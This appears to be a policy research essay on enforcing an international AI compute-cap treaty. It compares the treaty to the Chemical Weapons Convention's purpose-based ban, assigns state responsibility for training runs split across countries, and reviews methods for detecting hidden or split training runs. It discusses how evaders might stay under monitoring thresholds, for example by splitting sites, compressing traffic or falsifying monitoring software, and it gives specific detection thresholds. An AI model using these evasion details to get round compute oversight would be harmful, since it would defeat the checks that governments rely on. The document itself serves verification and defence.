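Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg story, reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's former head. Exporting those chips to China without a licence would be illegal regardless of how BIS treats renting.

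The Megaspeed investigation was slow compared with AI training. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Commerce Department opened it in 2024, asked NVIDIA for sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials that June. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month, but Megaspeed was not blacklisted until 17 months later. A treaty body that asked about ownership only after becoming suspicious would be too late to stop a run that takes days, so buyers and renters need to disclose their owners before they get the chips.

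American law restricts who gets computing, while a compute treaty would restrict how much computing goes into one model, whoever trains it. If Indonesia were a member of the draft agreement, 2,300 chips there would have to be in a declared and monitored facility, and inspectors would examine a large run there regardless of the customer's nationality. Renting abroad would help an evader mainly when the host country is outside the treaty or when the evader divides the work among several hosts.

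### Which state has to answer

In Article IV of the draft, each state promises to "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct an oversized run. These words refer to where the entity is, not where the computing takes place. Suppose a parent company in state A has a subsidiary in state B, which trains one model on rented chips in states C and D. It uses 6 × 10^23 FLOP in each, for a total of 1.2 × 10^24.

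The total computing clearly violates the draft, but it is much less clear which government is responsible, because each has an excuse. A can argue that the subsidiary is a separate company within B's jurisdiction. B has authority over the subsidiary but cannot inspect data centres in other countries. C and D can say that the customer has no office on their territory, that the local operator only rented out machines, and that the computing within their borders was below the ceiling.

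The host state and the customer's state should both be responsible, for different things. Officials in the host states, C and D, can enter the buildings and switch off the machines, but each state knows about only half of the run. The customer's state, A, can demand records from the parent company and order it to stop, but cannot check what is happening on foreign chips.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires each state to prohibit banned activities by anyone on its territory, and to extend its criminal law to its own nationals who carry them out abroad. The extension covers only natural persons, so a compute treaty that copied it would cover an engineer who travelled to a foreign data centre, but not the company that employed the engineer and rented the chips.

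A better wording would be: "Each Party shall prevent training above the Strict Threshold (a) on AI chips in its territory, whoever uses them, and (b) by its nationals and companies, and by entities they control, wherever the chips are." In the example, (a) applies to C and D, and (b) applies to A and B. Hosts should also report the final customer and the amount of computing to the Technical Body, because only it could connect the two halves of the run before the total passed the threshold.

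Some governments will object that (b) lets a foreign state give orders to companies on their soil. This objection has less force between members, since they will all have accepted the same ceiling. Another risk is that each state waits for another to act. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state can hold each of them to account, so none can avoid responsibility by blaming the others. It would still be unfair to punish C if it reported its half accurately and had no way of knowing about D's. C should be required to stop the work once the Technical Body tells it the total, and should face sanctions only if it doesn't.

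Host governments will need some capacity of their own for this. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Singapore and Malaysia are investigating whether servers that passed through Malaysia went on to other destinations in breach of declarations or rules. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those figures would help to measure capacity, but not to identify customers. The United States instead threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing against countries that tolerate evasion of its new rule. A treaty could offer small host states inspectors and technical help before resorting to penalties.

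If the host is outside the treaty and the customer's state is a member, only duty (b) applies, and enforcement depends on what the parent company's records show. If a company from a non-member state rents chips in a member state, duty (a) is enough, because the host can refuse service. If both states are outside the treaty, neither duty applies, and members can only withhold the chips.

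## Adding a ban defined by purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does

The rules considered so far add up computing or chips and compare the total with a threshold. Someone who finds an arrangement these rules don't cover can stay under the threshold without violating them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has 193 members, deals with a similar problem by also prohibiting any toxic chemical that someone holds for a forbidden purpose, whatever the amount and whether or not the treaty lists it. This rule is called the general purpose criterion and is unrelated to general-purpose AI.

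### Two layers

The OPCW, or Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, carries out the Convention and publishes its text. Article II defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill people or animals, incapacitate them for a time or harm them permanently through its chemical action on life processes. Every such chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it meets two conditions:

- Its holder must intend it for a permitted purpose. These are peaceful uses such as industry, farming, medicine and research; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that don't depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.
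- The "types and quantities" must be consistent with that purpose.

The second condition gives inspectors something to measure. If a laboratory needs a few grams of nerve agent to test antidotes but has ten kilograms, inspectors can reject its explanation without knowing what its director intended.

The other layer is three lists of chemicals, called schedules, with thresholds that determine what members must declare and what the OPCW routinely inspects. Under the Convention's annex, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, while Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses widely.

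| Group | Examples | Yearly amount above which a site must declare | Yearly amount above which it faces routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve agents, mustard gas | 100 grams, for research, medical and pharmaceutical laboratories | Same |
| Schedule 2 | Precursors with limited industrial uses | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
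| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 for some types | 200 tonnes |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a factory that makes 25 tonnes of phosgene a year for plastics does not have to declare it, because the threshold is 30 tonnes. If the owner sets aside one cylinder to fill a shell, that cylinder is still a chemical weapon. Being below the threshold removes the duty to declare but does not make a weapon lawful. Iran's argument that its uranium imports were exempt from one rule because the quantity counted as small under another would fail under the Convention.

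Article II also exempts plants with a capacity below one tonne from its definition of a chemical weapons production facility, but a weapon made in an exempt plant still counts as a chemical weapon. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, because water companies everywhere use it, but OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used it as a chemical weapon in 2018.

The drafters deliberately made the definition of chemical weapons broad. According to the U.S. *Senate Executive Report 104-33*, it covers "all known, unknown and future toxic chemicals" in types and quantities that permitted purposes can't justify.

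### Weapons kept in two parts

The Convention's treatment of binary weapons is a close precedent for a rule on splitting. A binary shell keeps two chemicals apart until someone fires it. The chemicals then mix and form a nerve agent. Each chemical is much less dangerous than the agent, and one may be an ordinary industrial product.

Article II covers precursors as well as finished toxic chemicals. It defines a precursor as any reactant that takes part "at any stage" in producing a toxic chemical "by whatever method", and expressly includes the components of binary and multicomponent systems. A state therefore can't store the two components of a binary weapon in different warehouses, or buy them from different companies, and claim that it has no chemical weapons. A paint manufacturer that buys one of those components in ordinary amounts acts lawfully because its purpose is different.

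A ban defined by purpose could cover a partly trained checkpoint, or one site's updates, as a component of a larger model. It would not need to specify when two training runs count as one.

### How the criterion dealt with Novichok

In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Three months later, a woman in a nearby town died after spraying herself with the same nerve agent from a discarded perfume bottle. The agent belonged to the Novichok group, which the Soviet Union had developed during the Cold War. It was not on any of the Convention's schedules, although *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) points out that Schedule 2 already covered a few related compounds.

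Costanzi and Koblentz stress that the Convention nevertheless prohibited using any of these chemicals as a weapon. Britain accused Russia of either acting deliberately or failing to control its own materials. Russia denied the facts, which was its only real defence, because the ban covered any poison used as a weapon, whether or not it was listed.

Western governments knew about these agents by the 1990s, but kept them out of the negotiations to protect their intelligence sources and avoid publicising a new class of weapon. A compute treaty could face the same difficulty. A public list of prohibited ways to split training would show evaders which methods work and which the authorities have overlooked. A ban based on purpose can cover a method without describing it.

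In November 2019, the members agreed to the first changes to the schedules. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States had proposed two families of Novichok agents, defined so broadly that one type of variation alone allowed about 300 billion structures. Russia's proposals covered only seven compounds in those families. The members adopted the broad version, together with some other chemicals that Russia had proposed, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok-type chemical. The chemical shared structural features with two of the new entries, but neither covered it. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

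The listing did bring these chemicals under routine inspection. Members had to declare laboratories and other sites working with them, except laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. They did not have to declare sites they had already dismantled. Costanzi and Koblentz note that in April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced the demolition of the institute where Soviet chemists reportedly developed Novichok.

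The Convention also didn't specify what members had to declare after a change to the schedules, so the OPCW (2020) had to work this out from existing provisions. A compute treaty is likely to change its thresholds more often, so it should specify what owners of newly covered chips must declare and require them to keep records of clusters they have closed.

### When states disagree about a permitted purpose

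A ban based on purpose depends on agreement about which purposes are lawful. In October 2002, Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of powerful opioids. More than 120 of about 800 hostages died, most of them from the aerosol. Because the Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, Russia could argue that it had acted lawfully.

Members took 19 years to settle on an answer. In December 2021, they voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions and Russia opposed, to adopt an understanding that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Hospitals can still use the same drugs as anaesthetics. A state that rejected the decision can argue that a majority's interpretation does not bind it, since the Vienna Convention gives special weight to later agreements on interpretation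 only when they are between the parties.

In a compute treaty, the disputed purpose would probably be safety research. A laboratory might say it needs a very large model to study how such models become dangerous. Article IV of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets the Coalition Technical Body authorise exceptions for "safety evaluations", medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that its director-general considers safe, even above the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. China and the United States could each veto an exception. The veto protects against an overly generous director-general, but either country could also block an interpretation like the one of 2021. The treaty itself should therefore state that calling a training run research does not make it lawful to exceed the ceiling. An exception would need advance approval for a fixed amount of computing.

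### Limits of inspection

The criterion covers much more than the routine inspections do. Those inspections cover sites with listed chemicals and plants that make very large amounts of unlisted organic ones. Before June 2020, a research laboratory could have worked on the Salisbury agent without routine inspection of that work. A state that held the agent as a weapon had to declare it, but the OPCW had no regular means of checking.

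Members may request a challenge inspection at any site, whatever chemicals are there, but none is publicly known to have done so since the Convention took effect in 1997. In the Salisbury case, Britain did not begin with the Convention's formal clarification procedure, although Russia invited it to. In October 2021, however, Britain and 44 other members used it to question Russia about Navalny.

A compute treaty with the same structure would have a similar gap at unregistered sites. The purpose criterion would outlaw a secret plan to train a model at two offices with 16 chips each, but it would give nobody a reason to visit the offices. It would be more useful at registered facilities, where the draft agreement already provides for continuous monitoring and inspectors could ask what a series of small runs is for.

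### Copying the criterion into national law

Governments have written the definition into law differently. India's act, reproduced by Indian Kanoon, refers to the purposes permitted "under the Convention". Botswana's, in Botswana Laws' *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)*, lists peaceful purposes, protection and law enforcement within the state, but omits the Convention's category of military uses that don't depend on toxicity. An army that stores toxic rocket fuel would easily fit that category, but in Botswana it might have to argue that its purpose was peaceful.

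Such differences have rarely mattered much for chemicals, but they would matter more for AI training because developers can rent chips in whichever country has the broadest list of permitted purposes. A compute treaty should follow the Indian approach and require national laws to refer to the treaty's own list, including any later changes.

The U.S. Code's definition of a chemical weapon follows the Convention's almost word for word, and it led to a criminal case that had nothing to do with warfare. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered her close friend's baby. She took an arsenic compound from her employer, bought a second chemical online, and spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend usually noticed the chemicals, and her only injury was a minor thumb burn that she rinsed with water. Federal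 prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and she received a six-year sentence.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed to overturn the conviction. Six held that Congress had not clearly intended the law to cover a local crime of the kind states normally prosecute. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that, on the government's reading, a parent who considered killing the family goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon. The other three thought the law's wording plainly covered what Bond did, but that Congress had no power to apply it to her.

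A ban on AI training that worked the same way would presume every training run unlawful until its developer gave a permitted purpose. Taken literally, this would include a student training a small model on a laptop. A court might read the ban narrowly to exclude such trivial conduct, as the Supreme Court did in Bond's case, but that reading can also help an evader, because each piece of a split training run looks trivial on its own.

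The exemption should therefore depend on the total compute planned for a model, not the size of each piece. National law could exempt anyone whose model will stay below 10^22 FLOP, including compute inherited from earlier models and any later stages already planned. That would protect the student but not a developer who plans a hundred runs of that size for one model.

### A version for AI training

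Proposals for AI treaties often draw on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but mostly for rules other than its general purpose criterion. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), the draft that limits AI systems by the compute used to develop them, incorporates some of the convention's principles. Scher and colleagues cite its challenge inspections, restrictions on transfers and treatment of production facilities. If anyone has proposed applying the general purpose criterion to AI training, the proposal is not well known.

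The Convention's main terms could correspond to these parts of a compute treaty:

| Chemical Weapons Convention | Compute treaty |
|---|---|
| Toxic chemical | Model whose total compute exceeds the ceiling |
| Precursor | Checkpoint, update from another site, or data generated for the model |
| Permitted purpose | Use that the treaty lists or the Technical Body has approved |
| Fitting types and quantities | Kind of model, amount of computing and layout of sites that suit the stated use |
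| Schedules and tonnages | Registration above 16 H100-equivalents and approval above 10^22 FLOP |

The clause could read: "No Party shall conduct, or permit anyone to conduct, training of any size with the aim of producing a model above the Strict Threshold, however the organisers divide the work." Unlike the Convention, this wording puts the burden of proving the aim on the accuser, so small developers would not have to justify themselves. A second sentence could add: "In judging that aim, the Technical Body shall consider whether the kind of model, the amount of computing and the layout of the sites fit the stated purpose."

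The purpose clause could allow earlier intervention than a lineage-based compute count alone. If a developer trains one model through many runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each, the lineage total does not pass the ceiling until after the hundredth run. Under the purpose clause, the first run would be a violation if a project plan showed that the series was intended to pass the ceiling. Early intervention matters because a large registered facility could complete the whole series in about a week.

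Suppose a company rents 16 H100s from each of twelve cloud providers for 30 days and says it is training a translation model with 3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. By the usual formula, this takes 6 × 3 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^11, or 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP, too little to need approval under the draft. At the chip speed assumed in the draft, 16 chips would finish in about four days. All 192 chips could perform roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP in the 30 days, over 90 times what the stated model requires.

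The company would have to explain both its surplus capacity and its use of twelve providers, since dividing a small run among them makes it slower and more complicated. It might say that it uses the remaining capacity to train many models or serve customers, and inspectors could check that against its records. Twelve hospitals training a diagnostic model together would have a better explanation for using separate sites, because each may have to keep its patients' records in its own building.

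For unlisted chemicals, Article II of the Convention defines a production facility by whether the chemical has any permitted use above one tonne a year in the country concerned. A compute treaty could include a similar test of whether anyone in a country has an ordinary use for a particular arrangement of sites at the scale in question. The test would be harder to apply to computing, because the same chips and connections can serve so many uses.

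### Nobody knows a model's abilities before training

Chemists can make a small amount of a new compound and test how toxic it is before anyone makes a tonne. They can still disagree about its toxicity. Costanzi and Koblentz, for example, report that recent computer studies do not support the extreme toxicity that a Soviet chemist attributed to Novichok agents. But the criterion requires only that a chemical can cause serious harm, which is usually easy to establish.

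An AI treaty can't rely on a similar test, because a smaller version of a model may lack the ability that makes the larger one dangerous. This is a problem for any clause that forbids training "toward superintelligence". The draft agreement defines superintelligence as an AI able to destroy humanity. A developer could honestly deny aiming for that, and inspectors would then have to prove that the developer intended to build something it did not know how to recognise.

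At present, some developers' public statements would be evidence of a banned purpose. Scher and colleagues note that many AI laboratories openly state that they aim to build systems that surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. But laboratories would have a strong reason to stop publishing such goals once a treaty made them illegal, so a clause that depended on public statements would soon lose most of its evidence.

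Negotiators would do better to define the prohibited aim as a model above the compute ceiling, because a developer has to plan its compute in advance and that planning leaves a record in budgets, chip orders and training schedules. But this clause, like the ceiling itself, would not cover a developer who gets the same abilities from less compute. Negotiators could add a few specific prohibited abilities, such as automating AI research, but inspectors would then need convincing evidence, such as internal targets or the results of tests on earlier versions. Basing sanctions on those additions alone would be risky.

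### General models have no single purpose

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, describes AI as an enabling technology with countless non-military uses and concludes that a ban on all its military applications is probably infeasible. Phosgene also has both military and civilian uses, so this is not by itself a reason to reject a ban defined by purpose. But inspectors can calculate roughly how much phosgene a plastics factory needs, while almost any amount of computing is consistent with building a better general assistant.

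The test of types and quantities therefore works fairly well for a translation or weather model but poorly for a chatbot. A developer trying to avoid the test could describe every model as a general assistant. This would be easy if a compute treaty copied the Convention's broad category of "other peaceful purposes".

A treaty can reduce the problem by giving general models a fixed compute allowance. Developers could train them below the ceiling and would need approval above 10^22 FLOP, but they could never cite "general use" to justify a larger total. They would also have to identify the earlier model each run starts from and any later runs they plan. Inspectors could then compare those plans with the chips the developer has bought or rented, without having to decide what a general assistant is for.

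For general models, then, the numerical ceiling would still be the main limit on training. The purpose clause would mainly cover attempts to exceed that ceiling, and ways of splitting training that the drafters had not foreseen.

### The presumption in the draft agreement

Article II of the draft agreement already has a rule about aims. Development that the Technical Body has not authorised and that violates Article IV's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The draft therefore infers the purpose from an unlawful quantity, whereas under the Convention a forbidden purpose makes even a small quantity of a chemical unlawful.

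This makes exceeding a limit a more serious violation, because it turns excess computing into a breach of Article I, which bans seeking to develop superintelligence. It does not help prove that someone exceeded the limit, but once that is proven, the accuser does not also have to prove what the developer hoped the model would be able to do. That is sensible for a single undeclared run far above the ceiling, because a model's abilities are unpredictable.

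But the presumption does not cover split runs, because each piece stays within Article IV's limits. It would apply to a national weather service that trains a forecasting model with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP and forgets to ask for an exception. The service could not rebut the presumption, even though the Technical Body might well have approved the model.

Article I comes closer to the Convention's approach. It forbids states from engaging in or permitting activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement". This would be a broad ban, independent of the thresholds, if it did not include the phrase "as described in this Agreement". Because of that phrase, an accuser has to find the activity described in another article, and no other article describes a series of small permitted runs.

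The draft's whistleblower protection is broader than its bans. Article X covers people who report "evasion of verification" or other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. An employee could therefore be protected for reporting a plan to split a training run, even if the Technical Body then found that the plan did not violate the treaty.

The purpose clause would correct this, and a second presumption could help enforce it: "Where the amount of computing or the layout of sites does not fit the stated purpose, the Technical Body may presume an aim to exceed the Strict Threshold unless the organisers show otherwise." Unlike the existing presumption, this one would apply before a run passed the ceiling. It would also give the translation company, the hospitals and the weather service a chance to explain their work.

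## Finding the pieces and proving they belong together

A presumption is useful only after inspectors have found something that needs explaining. To act against a split run, they have to find at least one site, link it to the others, and show that the total computing exceeds the limit. Evidence that helps with one task may be useless for another. For example, a satellite image can show a building full of chips but not which model they are training.

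### Small sites are the hardest to find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how well verification would work as a treaty's limits fell. They expect that governments could keep control of new chips, because very few companies make them, and of chips in facilities that inspectors already monitor. But they think inspectors could not reliably find hidden facilities at lower limits.

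Satellites can usually recognise the cooling equipment of a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts. A facility with 100 has no distinctive outward feature, and its electricity use resembles that of millions of other commercial customers. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the draft agreement's registration limit is 16 H100s, which would draw only about 21 kilowatts at the rate given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart.

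More AI chips can be traced through sales records than through satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located facilities holding only 15%. About 4.5 million chips have no identified owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million.

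The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. In *Introducing Plan A*, it estimates that the United States and China could together locate 98.5% of existing chips, partly from the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA. In *additional research for plan a*, the group acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about its model of secret projects. Even if the estimate is right, the other 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 32 H100s split between two sites, so the missing chips could supply more than 9,000 such pairs of sites.

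### Flagging split runs in rented computing

Rented chips are easier to check because the provider already keeps records. Seferis and Fist propose two algorithms that use these records to pick out customers for inspection. They assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training, and that each provider knows its customers and measures their jobs. Providers would share this information with one another or a central body, using code numbers instead of names. Providers already take most of these measurements, but the sharing is only partly in place.

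The first algorithm sorts individual jobs. Its inputs are the purpose the customer declares, the number of operations the rented chips could perform, the length of the job, and the bandwidth between its servers. If the customer declares training, the algorithm labels the job "training". Otherwise it compares the job's total operations (C), operations per second (R) and bandwidth (B) with a threshold for each. It labels the job "training" if all three thresholds are reached, and "potentially training" if only one or two are. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold for C at 10^24, so that the algorithm also flags pieces of a larger run.

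The second algorithm looks at all of one customer's jobs together:

1. It takes every possible period between the start of the earliest job and the end of the last, and collects the jobs in that period that might be training.
2. It adds up the operations of jobs that follow one another. It compares the sum with the legal threshold, and the sum divided by the elapsed time with R.
3. It looks for jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data (D), and makes the same two comparisons for their sum.
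4. It repeats the comparisons for sequential and parallel jobs combined.

If any of these figures reaches its threshold, the algorithm marks the customer "to be inspected". It does not check whether a later job started from an earlier job's checkpoint, so it also adds up the compute of unrelated models. That is acceptable because the test only leads to an inspection.

Seferis and Fist would set the rate threshold, R, so low that nobody below it could train a frontier model in less than three or four years. For 10^26 operations in three years, R is about 10^18 operations per second, or 1,060 H100s at the chip speed assumed in the draft agreement. Any series of jobs that reaches 10^26 operations in less than three years must exceed that rate, so the test of total operations adds little. But on a literal reading, the algorithm also flags a customer who rents 1,100 H100s for a single day.

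At a treaty ceiling of 10^24, the same method would flag anyone who rents 11 H100s. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect that only a few companies can afford frontier training, but that reasoning fails when 11 chips are enough. A treaty body could instead order inspections based on a customer's total over two years, and use the rate only to decide who gets a questionnaire.

A regulator would need to correct two details in the second algorithm before adopting it. As written, the algorithm collects jobs marked "potentially training" and omits those marked "training", which is surely a mistake. It also examines one customer at a time, so it would not connect two companies that train a model together unless someone had already linked them through ownership or funding. Comparing data exchange across all customers would fix the second problem.

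D must also be set carefully. Seferis and Fist would multiply the size of a frontier model by the number of updates, then reduce the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, ordinary training would send about 630 petabytes from each site. They argue that a thousandth of that traffic, or 630 terabytes, would still be easy to detect. But Covenant-72B's methods reduced traffic by a factor of about 4,400, which here would leave about 140 terabytes. D should therefore be at most one ten-thousandth of normal traffic, an amount a cloud provider could still measure easily.

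Seferis and Fist concede that detection could fail in one case, when training involves almost no exchange of data. A developer might train several specialised parts of a model separately and join them at the end. The lineage rule would count all the parts, but inspectors would find little in network records to suggest that they were connected. Seferis and Fist think that chips that can certify what they have run might then be necessary.

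Seferis and Fist support these algorithms only by argument and did not test them on a provider's records. They note that public collections of such records do not represent frontier training. They also report no error rates, so a treaty body would need to test the algorithms on real customers before relying on the results.

### Rahman's ratings for privately held sites

An owner who buys chips and keeps them in an office has no cloud provider recording their use. Rahman rated several measures against split runs on hardware of this kind:

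| Measure | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Financial intelligence | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

These are one researcher's judgements, and none of the measures scores "high" against a state. Rahman recommends using them together.

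A chip registry records who has each chip and when it changes hands or goes out of use. It is particularly useful against split runs because they waste computing and so need more chips in total. With location checks, each chip also responds to signals from servers at known places. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres from the server. That may show which country the chip is in, but not whether two groups of chips share a building. If many chips stopped responding at once, that would be a reason to investigate. But most existing chips don't support location checks, and Rahman expects this gap to last until owners replace them.

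Whistleblower programmes work with existing hardware. The US securities regulator pays people who report violations 10–30% of the resulting penalty, and the Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reports of AI chip smuggling. Rahman rates these programmes low against states because one country cannot easily reach or protect people inside another government's secret project. A treaty body would also have no fine to share if the evader were a government, so it would need its own reward fund.

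As a precedent for challenge inspections, Rahman cites the 18 short-notice visits a year that the United States and Russia used to check each other's nuclear forces from 2011. Those visits were to declared bases, so they are a weak precedent for entering an undeclared office. But they do show that rivals can accept frequent inspections when they have agreed on the procedure in advance.

Financial intelligence means looking for unusual purchases and payments. Rahman thinks private companies in market economies could hardly conceal purchases as large as the $441 million configuration that matches Llama 3.1-405B. The configuration for the draft agreement's ceiling costs $1.6 million, an ordinary purchase for many companies. At that scale, payments would be more useful for linking sites that inspectors had already found than for finding new ones.

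### Why the two papers disagree about network traffic

Seferis and Fist rely on network traffic to link parallel jobs, while Rahman rates traffic monitoring as very ineffective against both states and private evaders. The two assessments are compatible because they concern different observers. A cloud provider can measure the data entering and leaving each customer's job, and regular exchanges stand out because a training job normally has little reason to exchange data with anyone outside. An internet provider sees encrypted traffic from huge numbers of homes and offices and does not know which of them have AI chips. A small training site's traffic is not unusual enough to identify it among them.

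A treaty should therefore require traffic records from cloud providers and registered facilities, without asking internet companies to search everyone's traffic.

### Limiting the links between registered chips

Inspectors could also restrict how fast groups of chips in a registered facility communicate. A facility that only answers users' queries needs little traffic between its copies of a model, because each copy can work alone. A low enough limit would let the facility keep serving users but would make it very hard to train a large model across many servers.

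*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested this on two servers with two NVIDIA A100 chips each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while answering text queries averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images came closest to the paper's proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, at about 700 kilobytes per second.

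They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters using DiLoCo, with an exchange every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The exchanges still produced bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which the monitoring software flagged. The test did not include the compression that Covenant-72B used, which might make the exchanges harder to detect.

A hard limit on data transfer speed would be more robust than an alarm. In each round of Covenant-72B's training, a site downloaded up to 38 gigabytes after about 20 minutes of computing. With a limit of 1 megabyte per second, that download would take more than ten hours, making training roughly 30 times slower.

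Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge serious limitations in their experiment. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily falsify its reports. The limit does not restrict training within one group of chips. They also did not test reinforcement learning, in which most of the computing looks like answering queries. Loading a model onto the servers briefly exceeds the limit, so inspectors would need a procedure for allowing it.

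This work is also consistent with Rahman's. Rahman finds that a treaty cannot safely leave small sites unmonitored just because they have only internet connections. Sarbakysh and Moskvin study what happens when inspectors impose much lower connection speeds on chips they already know about. Interconnect limits could thus stop a registered facility from secretly contributing to a split run, but they cannot help find an unregistered one.

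### Several layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways of checking compliance. The three technical ones are security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. An evader might need extra accomplices to defeat one check, and would still face the others.

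Their proposal is for projects that use thousands of chips for months, but they expect whistleblower programmes and chip tracking from factory to disposal to remain useful when developers divide training among small clusters. They are less hopeful about inspections that rely on satellite images and public information to choose sites.

The sensors could help show how much computing a known facility has done. Inspectors would estimate the power and time its declared jobs should need and ask about any excess. But the estimates are imprecise, and a low ceiling leaves little room for error. In a facility with 10,000 H100s, a 1% error could conceal the work of 100 chips, which would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than four months.

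In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that decentralised training will lose almost no efficiency, so verification has to cover small data centres as well as large ones. One of their schemes would install special verification hardware in data centres. It would also build a separate data centre, checked by both rival governments, where they could analyse the results without exposing secrets. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

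A treaty that started sooner would have to rely mainly on people and paperwork. Scher and Thiergart think human sources could be ready in less than a year. Baker and colleagues think these methods would be the quickest to introduce, but are unsure how reliable they would be against a small, loyal and closely watched team.

More thorough inspections also create a political problem. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that each additional assurance may expose strategically valuable information, but that limiting this exposure leaves doubts which domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. A clause should therefore specify what inspectors may copy and where they may analyse it.

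### How the odds of discovery grow

More sites and more staff give an evader more chances to be found out. If each of n sites has an independent chance p of discovery during the run, and each of m people has an independent chance q of reporting it, the chance of at least one discovery is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n × (1 − q)^m

None of the sources gives measured values for p or q. The table assumes 1% per site and 0.5% per person, with a central team of ten people plus two more per site. The last column uses rates ten times lower. The site counts come from Rahman's configurations for 10^24 FLOP, 10^25 FLOP, GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B and 10^26 FLOP.

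| Sites | People | Discovery of a site | Report by a person | Either | Either, at a tenth of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 2% | 7% | 9% | 1% |
| 34 | 78 | 29% | 32% | 52% | 7% |
| 101 | 212 | 64% | 65% | 87% | 19% |
| 625 | 1,260 | 99.8% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | 72% |
| 4,706 | 9,422 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Under both assumptions, an evader would almost certainly fail to hide thousands of sites but could probably hide two. MIRI's argument about visiting technicians assumes "tens of thousands of nodes", several times as many as in Rahman's largest configuration.

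Assuming that people report independently is generous, because if one loyal company runs every site, or if technicians do not know what the machines are for, adding people raises the chance of a report much less than the table shows. The number of staff may also be wrong. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. At the assumed rate, there is a 76% chance that at least one of 287 people reports the run. But an evader who copied published methods could use a smaller team, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people needed.

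Doubling the number of sites roughly halves the length of a run, so the total time across all sites in which inspectors might find one stays about the same. But each extra site needs another purchase, delivery and installation, and more people know about it. Rahman points out that this gives evaders a reason to use fewer sites for longer, but that the risk grows over time, which gives them a reason to keep runs short.

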